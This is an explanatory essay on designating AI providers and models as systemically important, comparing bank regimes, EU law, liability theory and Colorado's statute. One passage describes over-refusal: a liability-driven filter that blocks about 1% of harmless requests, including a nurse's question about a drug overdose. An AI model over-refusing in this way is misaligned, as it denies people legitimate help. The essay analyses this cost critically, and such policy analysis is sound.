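# Designating central AI firms, models and platforms as systemically important

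## What it means to designate a systemic hub

Designation is a legal act or automatic rule that places a named firm, service or model in a class with extra duties because many others depend on it. Such a hub might be a bank that owes money to half the banking system, or a company whose AI model thousands of other firms have built into their work. Regulators developed the technique for large banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and the European Union has since adapted it to very large online platforms and the most capable AI models. When an ordinary company fails, its owners, staff and customers bear most of the loss, but the failure or misuse of a hub can hurt people who never dealt with it. Designation is meant to make the hub guard against that wider harm beforehand.

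Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, is a convenient example. It reported over 300,000 business customers in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and by May 2026 it was describing enterprises that deploy Claude in their core operations (Anthropic, 2026). According to Fried (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October 2026, shows that nearly 2,000 customers pay it $1 million or more a year and that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000. Yet those Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. Spending is therefore a poor guide to dependence, since a retailer may pay very little for the model behind its customer-service desk and still be unable to run the desk without it.

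If three hundred lenders used Claude, a new version that misjudged one kind of loan applicant would spread harm from the hub. Even if the model worked as designed, a fraudster could spread harm through the hub by using it to write to the lenders' customers. Some customers already misuse Claude. Fried reports that Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who broke its policies or terms of service, though some outside experts think that much of this was distillation, which means querying a model on a large scale to train another.

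In such cases, responsibility falls mostly on whoever is closest to the victim. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. Duties fall mostly on organisations that buy or use AI, on platforms, and on firms already supervised for other reasons. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most developers of the most advanced models are based, so it doesn't show how US law treats Anthropic. But the findings do suggest why designation appeals to people who want developers themselves to have legal duties.

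### The four parts of a regime

Drafters of a designation regime must decide what to designate, what test to apply, what duties to impose, and how a designee can get off the list. American financial regulation offers an example of all four. Liner's *Understanding SIFIs* describes the rules for systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs) as they stood in 2016 and 2017.

The designation there applied to the company. EU law designates services when it regulates platforms and models when it regulates AI. This choice determines what the duties cover. Duties on a model may not cover a careless company that runs several smaller models, and duties on a company will not cover a faulty product that another firm has built with the designated company's model.

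Regulators can decide which firms to include by fixed threshold, by case-by-case judgement, or by both. Under the original American rule, any bank with more than $50 billion in assets was automatically a SIFI. For other financial companies, a council of regulators carried out a three-stage review, which could end with a judgement on whether a firm's distress would threaten the country's financial stability. Banks complained that the asset threshold missed important nuances, and non-banks complained that they could not predict the council's judgement. EU digital law uses both methods. A platform qualifies once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union. An AI model is presumed to have the capabilities that qualify it if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training), and the European Commission may also designate a model on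 other grounds. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object that a FLOP threshold may miss a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure while catching a large one that hardly anyone has integrated into other systems.

The extra duties of a SIFI included more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses first), enough liquid assets to meet sudden demands for cash, regular stress tests, and a "living will" that sets out how to wind the firm up. Liner says these duties aim to make failure less likely and to stop a firm that does fail from bringing down others. Only some of this carries over to AI. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, argue that capital has no analogue for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as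 produce text. A reserve of money can cover a bad loan but cannot undo an irreversible act.

The council took GE Capital off the list in June 2016 after its parent had broken it up, and the insurer AIG in September 2017 after it had shrunk to half its pre-crisis size. This kind of exit rewards a firm for becoming less central to the system. AI models have no obvious equivalent. Hacker and colleagues point out that, under the EU's wording, a model may lose its status merely because newer models have overtaken it, even if its risks and users haven't changed.

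Regulators could do without a list. *Systemic risk* (2010), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, recommended extra capital in proportion to each institution's contribution to systemic risk, on a continuous scale. This would remove the threshold at which one more billion in assets subjects an institution to a whole set of rules. It would also require measuring each institution's contribution, which is hard for banks and harder for AI models.

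### Systemic risk and its vocabulary

The starting point here is the BIS paper's definition of systemic risk: the risk that impairment of all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services, with potentially serious consequences for the real economy. A bank's loss on a risky investment becomes systemic only when it spills over to other participants in the financial system and to households and firms outside finance.

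Economists call such a spillover an externality, a cost that one party's conduct imposes on others. Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. An implicit guarantee is a widespread belief that the state would rescue a particular firm, even though no law requires it. The three reinforce one another. If lenders expect a rescue, they lend to the hub at lower rates, the hub grows and takes more risk, and the externality grows with it. The BIS paper proposed leaving a failed institution's creditors and trading partners exposed to loss, so that they would watch it more closely while it was still healthy.

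EU digital law uses "systemic risk" more broadly than financial regulation does. The Digital Services Act, the Union's law for online platforms, gives no single definition but lists categories of risk that the largest platforms must assess: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors. A recommendation system may be a systemic risk in this sense even when it works as its engineers intended. The EU AI Act ties its own definition to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with decades of research on finance, where the danger lies much more in how components interact than in the properties of any one of them.

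Their objection is strong conceptually, but they concede that legislators may still have practical reasons to start with a few powerful models, because a clear threshold is easy to apply and spares small firms. A law that regulates only the most advanced models for convenience should not be taken as evidence that only those models can do systemic harm.

### Three routes to harm

The most visible route is failure of the hub itself. One morning in September 2026, three rival services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, began to fail within an hour and a half of one another, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. The outages also affected the interface through which other firms' products reach Claude, and coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. All three providers had restored service by early afternoon in New York, according to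 eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. OpenAI blamed a routing error, but the companies' explanations left open whether the outages had a common cause. This matters because a backup provider protects a firm only if it does not fail at the same time as the main one.

Disruption of this sort seems to have become more frequent. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* relays an analysis of user complaints in which four major AI apps had 6 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted as high disruption when complaints exceeded ten times the service's median, so rapid user growth may explain part of the increase.

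Hubs can also fail financially. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no commitment beyond a year, but its computing contracts, which total about $637 billion, run for years and require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so Fried's figures indicate financial exposure rather than imminent collapse.

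Common-cause harm is different in that the hub keeps running. Many users suffer at once because they all rely on the same faulty component, as with the three hundred lenders above. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) lists systematic bias and exploited security flaws among the possible faults, and observes that individually reasonable choices of supplier add up to a collective vulnerability. (It counts outages too. They are kept apart here because the remedies differ: a backup system helps against an outage, which everyone notices, but nobody switches to a backup when the answers are wrong and look fine.)

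Suppose 1,000 firms each use a screening tool that fails on one day in a hundred. If the tools are independent, about 10 firms have a failure on an average day and roughly 20 on the worst day in a hundred. If all the firms use the same tool, the average is still 10, but all 1,000 fail together on one day in a hundred and none fail on the other days. Adding firms therefore dilutes the risk only if their tools are independent. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. When a fleet of agents runs on one shared model, the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, never drops below a fixed floor, however large the fleet becomes.

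They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor, and that policy must limit dependence on any single model in advance. Their numbers are illustrative, and part of the result follows from assuming that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which is disputable for many real systems. The conclusion is still a problem for designation, because duties to test and report may make a hub safer but leave it just as central, unless, as with GE Capital, they also give it a reason to shrink.

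Interaction harm arises from how several systems act on one another, and it can occur even when each works as its owner intended. For example, a purchasing agent at one manufacturer might read a rumour of a shortage and order extra stock. Agents at rival manufacturers might then notice the order, infer that the shortage is real and order more, until there is a shortage. In the simplest mathematical version, each agent's reaction is its own original reaction, e, plus a fraction d of the average reaction around it. The average then settles at e/(1 − d), which is twice the original reaction when d is 0.5 and ten times when d is 0.9. Nagaraj and Lee build a richer model of the same feedback and show that if agents defer to one another more under stress, they come to move together even without any shared shock.

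The two kinds of harm can overlap. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents at different firms may converge on similar strategies without collaborating, because they rely on similar models and overlapping data. A duty on the model's provider might reduce that similarity, but it would do little about rival agents that react badly to one another for other reasons. Hacker and colleagues count such multi-agent interactions among the risks that both EU laws overlook.

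### The AI supply chain

There are usually several organisations between a model and the person it harms. The provider develops the model and places it on the market. A cloud host runs the model on its computers. An integrator builds the model into a product or agent and sells it, and a deployer uses that product or agent in its own work. One company may hold more than one of these roles.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
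|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, test results, patterns of use across many customers | The model's abilities and safeguards, usage limits, retirement dates, whom it serves |
| Cloud host | Load, faults, billing | Capacity, and whether the service keeps running |
| Integrator | The design and records of its own product | The instructions, data and tools the model receives; which model to use |
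| Deployer | How its staff use the product and what happens in its own cases | Which tasks to hand over, human checks, fallback plans |
| Affected person | Often only the final decision | Very little, beyond a complaint or a lawsuit |

Integrators are more exposed to a provider's decisions than their position as customers suggests. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) gives the examples of an agency's reporting system and a retailer's customer-service bot that connect to Claude through Anthropic's platform. The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus include changes in usage limits and the retirement of models on which customers have built their workflows. A provider can therefore change how an integrator's product behaves even when the integrator has not changed its code.

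The model provider also depends on hubs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and Amazon supply Anthropic's computing, hold stakes in it and resell its models. Anthropic owes these two companies and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. According to Fried, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' cloud marketplaces. Anthropic and SpaceX, another large supplier, can each end their contract with 90 days' notice. If a regulator designated only the model provider, the firms that use its models might still depend indirectly on suppliers that had not been designated.

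Knowledge is scattered along the chain. Training fixes a model's capabilities and every product built on it inherits them, but, as Schwab and colleagues note, those capabilities are not visible from any single application. The lender in the earlier example therefore cannot tell whether other users of the model are seeing the same odd rejections. The provider might be able to find out, but it does not know which rejected applicants would have repaid. This complicates lawyers' usual advice to put the duty on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a biased model, that party is probably the provider. For an outage, it may be the host or a deployer with a fallback plan. In the case of the purchasing agents, it may be that no single party could have foreseen the shortage.

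## Placing duties on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

The idea of the least-cost avoider goes back to Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he took it as axiomatic that the main purpose of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Spending $100 to avoid $60 of damage makes society poorer, so some accidents are not worth preventing. When an accident is worth preventing, Calabresi wanted to put the responsibility on whoever could prevent it most cheaply. According to *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005), the economic question about accidents had until then been how best to compensate the victims. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that who pays also affects how carefully people behave.

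American courts often apply the Learned Hand test, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The court has to make this comparison itself. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an alternative in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). A court would decide only which party was in the best position to make the comparison, and would hold that party strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not it was careless. That party then has a reason to look for the right precaution, and the court doesn't need to know what it is. This is attractive for AI because few judges could say how to fix a model.

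*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) distinguishes the party best able to weigh the costs from the party best able to act on that assessment. In an AI supply chain, these may be different firms. An integrator might find that a model misreads medical abbreviations but be unable to retrain it.

Posner objects that Calabresi called negligence law absurd without studying how it worked, and cites later research finding that negligence liability reduced accidents, including car accidents. This is an argument against replacing negligence with strict liability, but not against the idea of the least-cost avoider, because a court can apply that idea within negligence law by expecting precautions only from the party for whom they cost less.

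### A worked example

Suppose a flaw in a model causes an expected loss of $10,000 at each of 1,000 deployers, or $10 million in total. The provider could prevent $7 million of this by spending $1 million on retraining. The deployers could prevent $9 million by checking the model's output, at a cost of $5,000 each, or $5 million in total. Calabresi's test is to minimize the sum of spending and remaining loss. That sum is $4 million if the provider acts and $6 million if the deployers do, so the duty should go to the provider, even though the deployers' checks would prevent more harm.

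Requiring both the retraining and the checks would waste money. Once the provider has retrained the model, only $3 million of loss remains, so the deployers would be spending $5 million to save $3 million at most. If their checks would have caught every error that the retraining removes, they would prevent only $2 million of the remaining loss.

Suppose instead that the loss depends mostly on local configuration, such as the instructions each deployer writes and the data it connects. The provider's $1 million then prevents only $0.5 million of loss, which is worse than doing nothing. The deployers' checks work as before, so the duty should move to them.

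| Who takes precautions | Spending | Total cost if the flaw is in the model | Total cost if the loss depends on configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Provider | $1m | $4m | $10.5m |
| Deployers | $5m | $6m | $6m |
| Both | $6m | $6m to $7m | $6.5m to $7m |

With these figures, the provider is the least-cost avoider only if it can prevent more than $5 million of the loss. A regulator who knew a model was involved but not why the harm occurred could easily place the duty on the wrong party.

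Deployers also differ from the average. In the first version, if the checks prevent a further 20% of the original loss after retraining, they are worth more than $5,000 to any deployer whose original loss was above $25,000, which might include a hospital. So a general duty on the provider is compatible with a further duty on a few deployers with a lot at stake.

The firms might arrange the repair without any law. If the deployers bore the whole loss, each could pay the provider $1,000 for a repair that would save the deployer $7,000. But a thousand firms would have to agree, each would prefer the others to pay, and much of the loss may fall on customers who have no part in the bargain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this last problem. In its model, each deployer pays the full cost of its own checking but bears only a fraction of the harm that checking would prevent. A deployer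 that bears a quarter of the harm stops checking when another dollar spent would still prevent $4 of harm.

### Gatekeepers and the lesson of Enron

So far the harm has been an accident. A provider is in a different position when a customer uses its model to commit fraud, because the provider is not the wrongdoer but supplies something the wrongdoer needs. Reinier Kraakman, a Harvard law professor, gave this kind of responsibility its name. Gatekeeper liability, as Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined it, falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. (It has nothing to do with the "gatekeepers" of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which are large designated platforms.)

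Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. Practicable penalties must have failed to deter serious misconduct. The gatekeeper's own incentives to stop it must be missing or inadequate. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, even if wrongdoers could take their business elsewhere. Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties.

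If a fraudster uses Claude to write to a lender's customers, the case easily meets some of these conditions. The police may never find him, while Anthropic can look for suspicious patterns of use and close his account. But he can open an account with another provider, or download a model and run it himself. Duties on all the leading providers would make switching harder than a duty on one, but would not stop him from using a downloaded model.

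Auditors are the classic gatekeepers, since a company needs their approval of its accounts to raise money from the public. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen kept a whole floor of auditors at Enron year-round, according to the Journal of Accountancy, yet Enron left billions of dollars of liabilities and losses out of its accounts. In Multinational Monitor's interview *Accounting For Bad Accounting*, the law professor John Coffee said that Andersen received about $27 million for auditing Enron in its last year and $28 million for other work. He doubted that a watchdog can do its job when it is paid by the firm it watches.

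The theory had been that no auditor would risk its reputation for one client. According to Knowledge at Wharton's report of a talk by Coffee, Andersen had 2,300 audit clients and revenue of $9 billion. The same report put Enron's fees at $100 million, well above the other figure but still only about 1% of Andersen's revenue. Andersen as a whole did not depend on Enron, though the people who worked on the account perhaps did. Barrett (2004), in *Enron and Andersen*, blames unconscious bias, conflicts of interest and a culture of selling other services to audit clients.

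In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee warns that Enron was too peculiar a company to prove a general failure of corporate governance, though he considers it a model case of gatekeeper failure. He also read a rise in earnings corrections as a sign that other auditors had become lax. American companies corrected their published earnings an average of 49 times a year between 1990 and 1997, and 156 times in 2000.

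AI providers have a similar conflict of interest, because they earn money from the customers they would have to refuse. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. Liability alone may not be enough to overcome this conflict. Investors could sue auditors long before Enron, and *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) lists as a known flaw that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. It adds that having several gatekeepers on one transaction can leave gaps between them. A provider, a cloud host and an integrator could each assume that another was screening the customer.

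Gatekeeper liability can also discourage a firm from looking for misuse. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor and did not hold it liable. In 1995 a New York court held its rival Prodigy to the strict standard of a publisher because it screened its users' messages. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision, but the problem is general. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, explains that a strictly liable firm may monitor too little if what it learns makes a court more likely to hold it liable. He suggests a negligence rule, under which a firm is liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor. An AI provider would then have less to fear from keeping good records of misuse.

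### Who can prevent what in the AI supply chain

The case for placing the duty on providers is strongest when the fault lies in the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of agents that reproduce sensitive training data or generate prohibited content. In these cases, a single safeguard in the model is more reliable than separate safeguards in every product built on it.

For many other harms, the relevant knowledge is spread along the chain, and the deployers who adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes. The gap in knowledge is wider for general-purpose models. The maker of a tool that only reads X-rays knows how hospitals will use it and often works with them on it. But developers of general-purpose models find many eventual uses hard or impossible to foresee, according to *Distinguishing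 Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025).

Suppose a provider knows that its model does badly on incomplete records, and a lender knows that many of its applicants have incomplete records. Neither can see the danger alone, so the cheapest precaution may be for the provider to tell the lender about the weakness. The worked example omits this possibility because it treats the two sides' precautions as alternatives. When one side's precautions make the other's more effective, both sides may need a duty.

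Providers that face heavy liability may also refuse too many requests. Imagine that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter stops 90 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or nearly 10,000. A provider that must pay for every harmful answer, and nothing for a wrongful refusal, has a reason to use this filter. It will lose some customers, but the lost revenue may be far smaller than the harm to, say, a nurse who needed an answer about a drug overdose. Zittrain cites an argument by Assaf Hamdani, another legal scholar, that strict liability would make online gatekeepers too cautious. At a hub, one bad filter is also a common cause of harm across every product built on the model.

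The argument for making the provider a gatekeeper is weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot close an account or recall a copy. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when someone downstream strips out a model's safeguards, liability should move from the developer towards the deployer or user. The paper makes this argument about models that customers reach through a provider's interface, but it seems at least as strong for downloaded models. Still, if the developer could foresee that users would remove the safeguards, it could have tested the model without them before release, which no one downstream could do. A duty to test before release therefore makes sense even where liability for every later misuse would not.

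Contracts can shift liability away from the party the law assigns it to. Kraakman notes that if both parties can pay and negotiating costs little, the law's choice of which one to hold liable has little effect on efficiency, since they can reallocate the burden between themselves. That may be true when a large bank buys from a large provider, but not when a small firm accepts standard terms. *Regulating AI Agents* cites evidence that software providers have sometimes made users manage risks they lacked practical control over. The people who suffer the harm also take no part in the negotiation, a point that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes about current AI contracts.

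Contracts can also help a provider to supervise. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators already require firms to write inspection rights into their contracts and to punish partners who break the rules. This helps regulators who are short of staff, but the paper warns that a badly designed scheme gives the supervising firm broad, unaccountable authority. An AI provider with the right to inspect thousands of companies and cut them off would have a great deal of this authority.

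Some deployers are too poor for liability to deter them. Suppose a start-up with $50,000 in assets has an agent with a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 million of damage. A $10,000 precaution would prevent this expected loss of $100,000. But the start-up can lose no more than its $50,000, so the precaution saves it only $5,000 in expected losses, and it has no financial reason to take it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes allocating liability by each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to remedy it afterwards. In this case, both criteria might support making the provider liable. But they can also support making different firms liable, and Kraakman cautions that liability for a firm that cannot monitor the wrongdoer may even reduce safety, because it lowers the wrongdoer's own expected liability. A provider's wealth is therefore a poor reason to make it liable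 for a configuration it never saw.

An intermediary may also have control. American brokers must check their customers' orders before sending them to an exchange, so they can stop a runaway trading program they did not write. A supplier whose software guides many competitors, as RealPage's does for landlords, can see patterns that no single customer can.

### Duties beforehand and liability afterwards

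Calabresi's argument is about who should bear the burden, which the law can impose before or after any harm. Designation mostly imposes it beforehand, while liability lets the firm choose its precautions and makes it pay if harm occurs.

In the first version of the worked example, strict liability on the provider would be enough. The provider would retrain the model without being told to, because its total cost would be $4 million if it retrained and $10 million if it didn't. In the second version, retraining would cost more than it saved, so under the same rule the provider would pay the $10 million. It might then require the deployers to check their output as a condition of service, but only if it could tell whether they were complying. A duty on the deployers would be more direct, provided the regulator knew in advance that configuration was the problem.

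Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa identify a weakness of liability when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows which could do it more cheaply. Care by one party lowers the expected liability of both, so each has a reason to leave precautions to the other, and together they take too few. A fine for breaking a safety rule is due whether or not an accident follows, so neither party gains by waiting for the other to act. The model assumes that the parties cannot bargain beforehand and that industry has not captured the regulator. Firms in an AI supply chain have contracts with each other, which should make the problem milder, though a provider can hardly negotiate precautions separately with 300,000 customers.

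Liability also depends on proof. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a chain in which one company supplies the data, another trains the model, another adapts it and another deploys it. A victim would struggle to show how much each contributed to the harm. The paper points to American rules on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor owes its share unless it proves otherwise. It also points to the American vaccine injury fund, which pays roughly 60% of its awards through settlements, without finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund would help victims of AI but would do little to prevent harm unless safer firms paid less into it.

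*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would hold whoever controls each layer of an AI system, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did, responsible for that layer's failures. A contract naming the deployer as owner of the whole system would not make the deployer responsible for layers it cannot control. This is close to the least-cost-avoider argument, since a firm can rarely repair what it doesn't control. The approach works less well when every layer functions but their combination causes harm.

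*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the law does not expose to liability will invest too little in prevention. In its example, an employee who approves an agent's last step can be held liable for an error, but the designer of the faulty memory system that caused it cannot. The paper also claims that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for such failures, which seems too strong given recent law in the EU and Colorado.

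### What the EU and Colorado have chosen

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product kills or injures someone, or damages private property or data. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. The Directive's explanatory recitals count providers of AI systems as manufacturers but do not mention providers of general-purpose models. However, a model inside a medical chatbot appears to fit the Directive's definition of a component, which includes intangible items.

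If a defective component makes a product defective, the victim can claim from the maker of the product, the maker of the component or both. Their liability is joint and several, so each can owe the victim the full amount. Whoever pays may then seek a contribution from the other under national law. No contract between them can reduce what they owe the victim. The product's maker may, however, agree in advance not to recover its money from a small software supplier, but a provider the size of Anthropic is too large to qualify for this exception.

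The Directive contains no test of who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but some of its rules have a similar effect. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions, much as in the second version of the worked example. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer can usually plead that a defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was a software update within its control. This exception matters for AI providers, who often change a model while customers are using it. They might still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but member states may remove that defence for particular kinds of product.

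Free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds it into a commercial product, the company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the software.

The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The Council of the EU's text of the recitals adds that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty.

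The Directive's main limitation is the kind of loss it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for pure financial loss or discrimination alone. The 1,000 deployers in the worked example would need another law to recover their lost profits, and so would a loan applicant seeking compensation after a biased model wrongly rejected them.

Under Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions about consumers, courts divide fault for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that contracts cannot protect either side from the cost of its own discriminatory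 acts, and that a developer is not liable if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended or advertised.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that this division replaces joint and several liability. The two rules produce different results when one party cannot pay. If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court puts 70% of the fault on a bankrupt deployer and 30% on the developer, she would receive $30,000 under Colorado's rule and $100,000 under joint and several liability. Colorado's rule is fairer to the developer, but it leaves the victim with the loss when the deployer is insolvent.

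The new law also moves Colorado away from imposing duties before harm occurs and towards liability afterwards. It drops the earlier act's duty of care, impact assessments and risk-management programmes, which EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* describes as important safety requirements. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that fear of liability may lead companies to take many of the same measures anyway. Large developers with legal departments may well do so, but deployers with little to lose from a lawsuit have less reason to.

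Dividing liability by fault also makes what each party owes depend on the percentages people assign, which may not be what lawmakers expect. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them assigned some to the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked for a new division. In 27% to 73% of the instances where participants had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the deployer. The participants read short descriptions online and decided alone, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another.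 Still, if the effect holds in court, proportionate liability would leave deployers paying less than their share. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care.

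## Systemically important banks

Legal liability does little good after a bank fails, because the bank has no money left to pay the people it has harmed. In September 2008 the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and banks around the world largely stopped lending to each other. The following month the government announced that it would put $125 billion into nine of the largest American banks, and Britain soon took a majority stake in Royal Bank of Scotland. The rescues slowed the panic, but they also gave lenders good reason to believe that governments would protect the biggest banks next time.

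In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body through which financial authorities coordinate their rules, published measures against systemic risk and moral hazard, including the first list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The FSB updates the list every November, and national authorities impose the duties that go with it. The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has the same 29 banks as the 2025 list, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

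### How the score works

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, designed the score behind the list. It estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Five categories count equally:

- size;
- interconnectedness, or how much the bank lends to and borrows from other financial firms;
- substitutability, or how hard it would be to replace services such as processing payments;
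- complexity, which includes its holdings of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else;
- cross-border activity.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to amend the American version, explains how the score is calculated. A bank divides its figure for each indicator by a global total, then weights the resulting shares and adds them to get a score in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB.

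Suppose a bank's shares are 4% for size, 3% for interconnectedness, 7% for substitutability, 4% for complexity and 3% for cross-border activity. The rule caps the substitutability category at 100 points, which corresponds to a share of 5%. The average of 4, 3, 5, 4 and 3 is 3.8%, so the bank scores 380. Its capital surcharge is therefore 2% of its risk-weighted assets, which count each loan or investment according to its risk. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra $20 billion of capital.

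| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The Basel Committee introduced the cap because a few banks that dominate payments and the safekeeping of securities were scoring higher than it had intended. In the example, the cap does not change the surcharge, because without it the bank would have scored 420 and stayed in the same bucket. The cap could make a large difference near a boundary, since this bank would have to hold another $5 billion of capital if its score rose from 429 to 430.

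Outsiders can check much of this because the Basel Committee (2025) publishes the global totals and each bank's indicators. The process is slow, however. BNP Paribas (2026), the only bank to move up a bucket this year, announced that its place in the third bucket is based on data from the end of 2025 and that the 2% buffer applies from 1 January 2028. France's own buffer for systemically important institutions also reaches 2% for the bank on that date, but only the higher of the two applies. A move to a lower bucket takes effect immediately unless the national authority delays it.

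### The other duties

The surcharge is one of four duties in the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). A bank that falls below its required buffer can keep operating, but it faces limits on dividends and discretionary bonuses. Its owners and managers therefore have a reason to rebuild capital well before the bank becomes insolvent.

The second duty is to have enough total loss-absorbing capacity, which consists of capital and certain long-term debt. If the bank fails, the authorities can cancel this debt or turn it into shares, so that bondholders rather than taxpayers pay for the rescue. The international standard is at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, or $180 billion for the bank in the example. The surcharge and other buffers are added to this minimum.

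The third duty concerns resolution, the official process for handling a failing bank outside ordinary bankruptcy. Each G-SIB must have a plan that covers the whole group, and senior regulators from the countries where it operates regularly review whether the plan would work. This is necessary because a large bank may have thousands of legal entities, and a court in one country can freeze assets that a subsidiary in another urgently needs.

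Fourth, supervisors watch G-SIBs more closely and expect more of their risk management, internal controls and data. For example, a G-SIB should be able to quickly add up what one borrower owes across all the bank's offices, which many banks struggled to do in 2008.

### The American surcharge and its revision

American G-SIBs also calculate a second score and must meet whichever surcharge is larger. The second method replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, meaning large sums borrowed from professional lenders who can soon ask for them back. It also multiplies most of a bank's figures by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by global totals.

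The second method is often much stricter. Migliorato (2025), in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring*, reported that the method gave JPMorgan Chase double the Basel surcharge. Six American banks now face higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method, and the gap is the widest on record, according to Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*.

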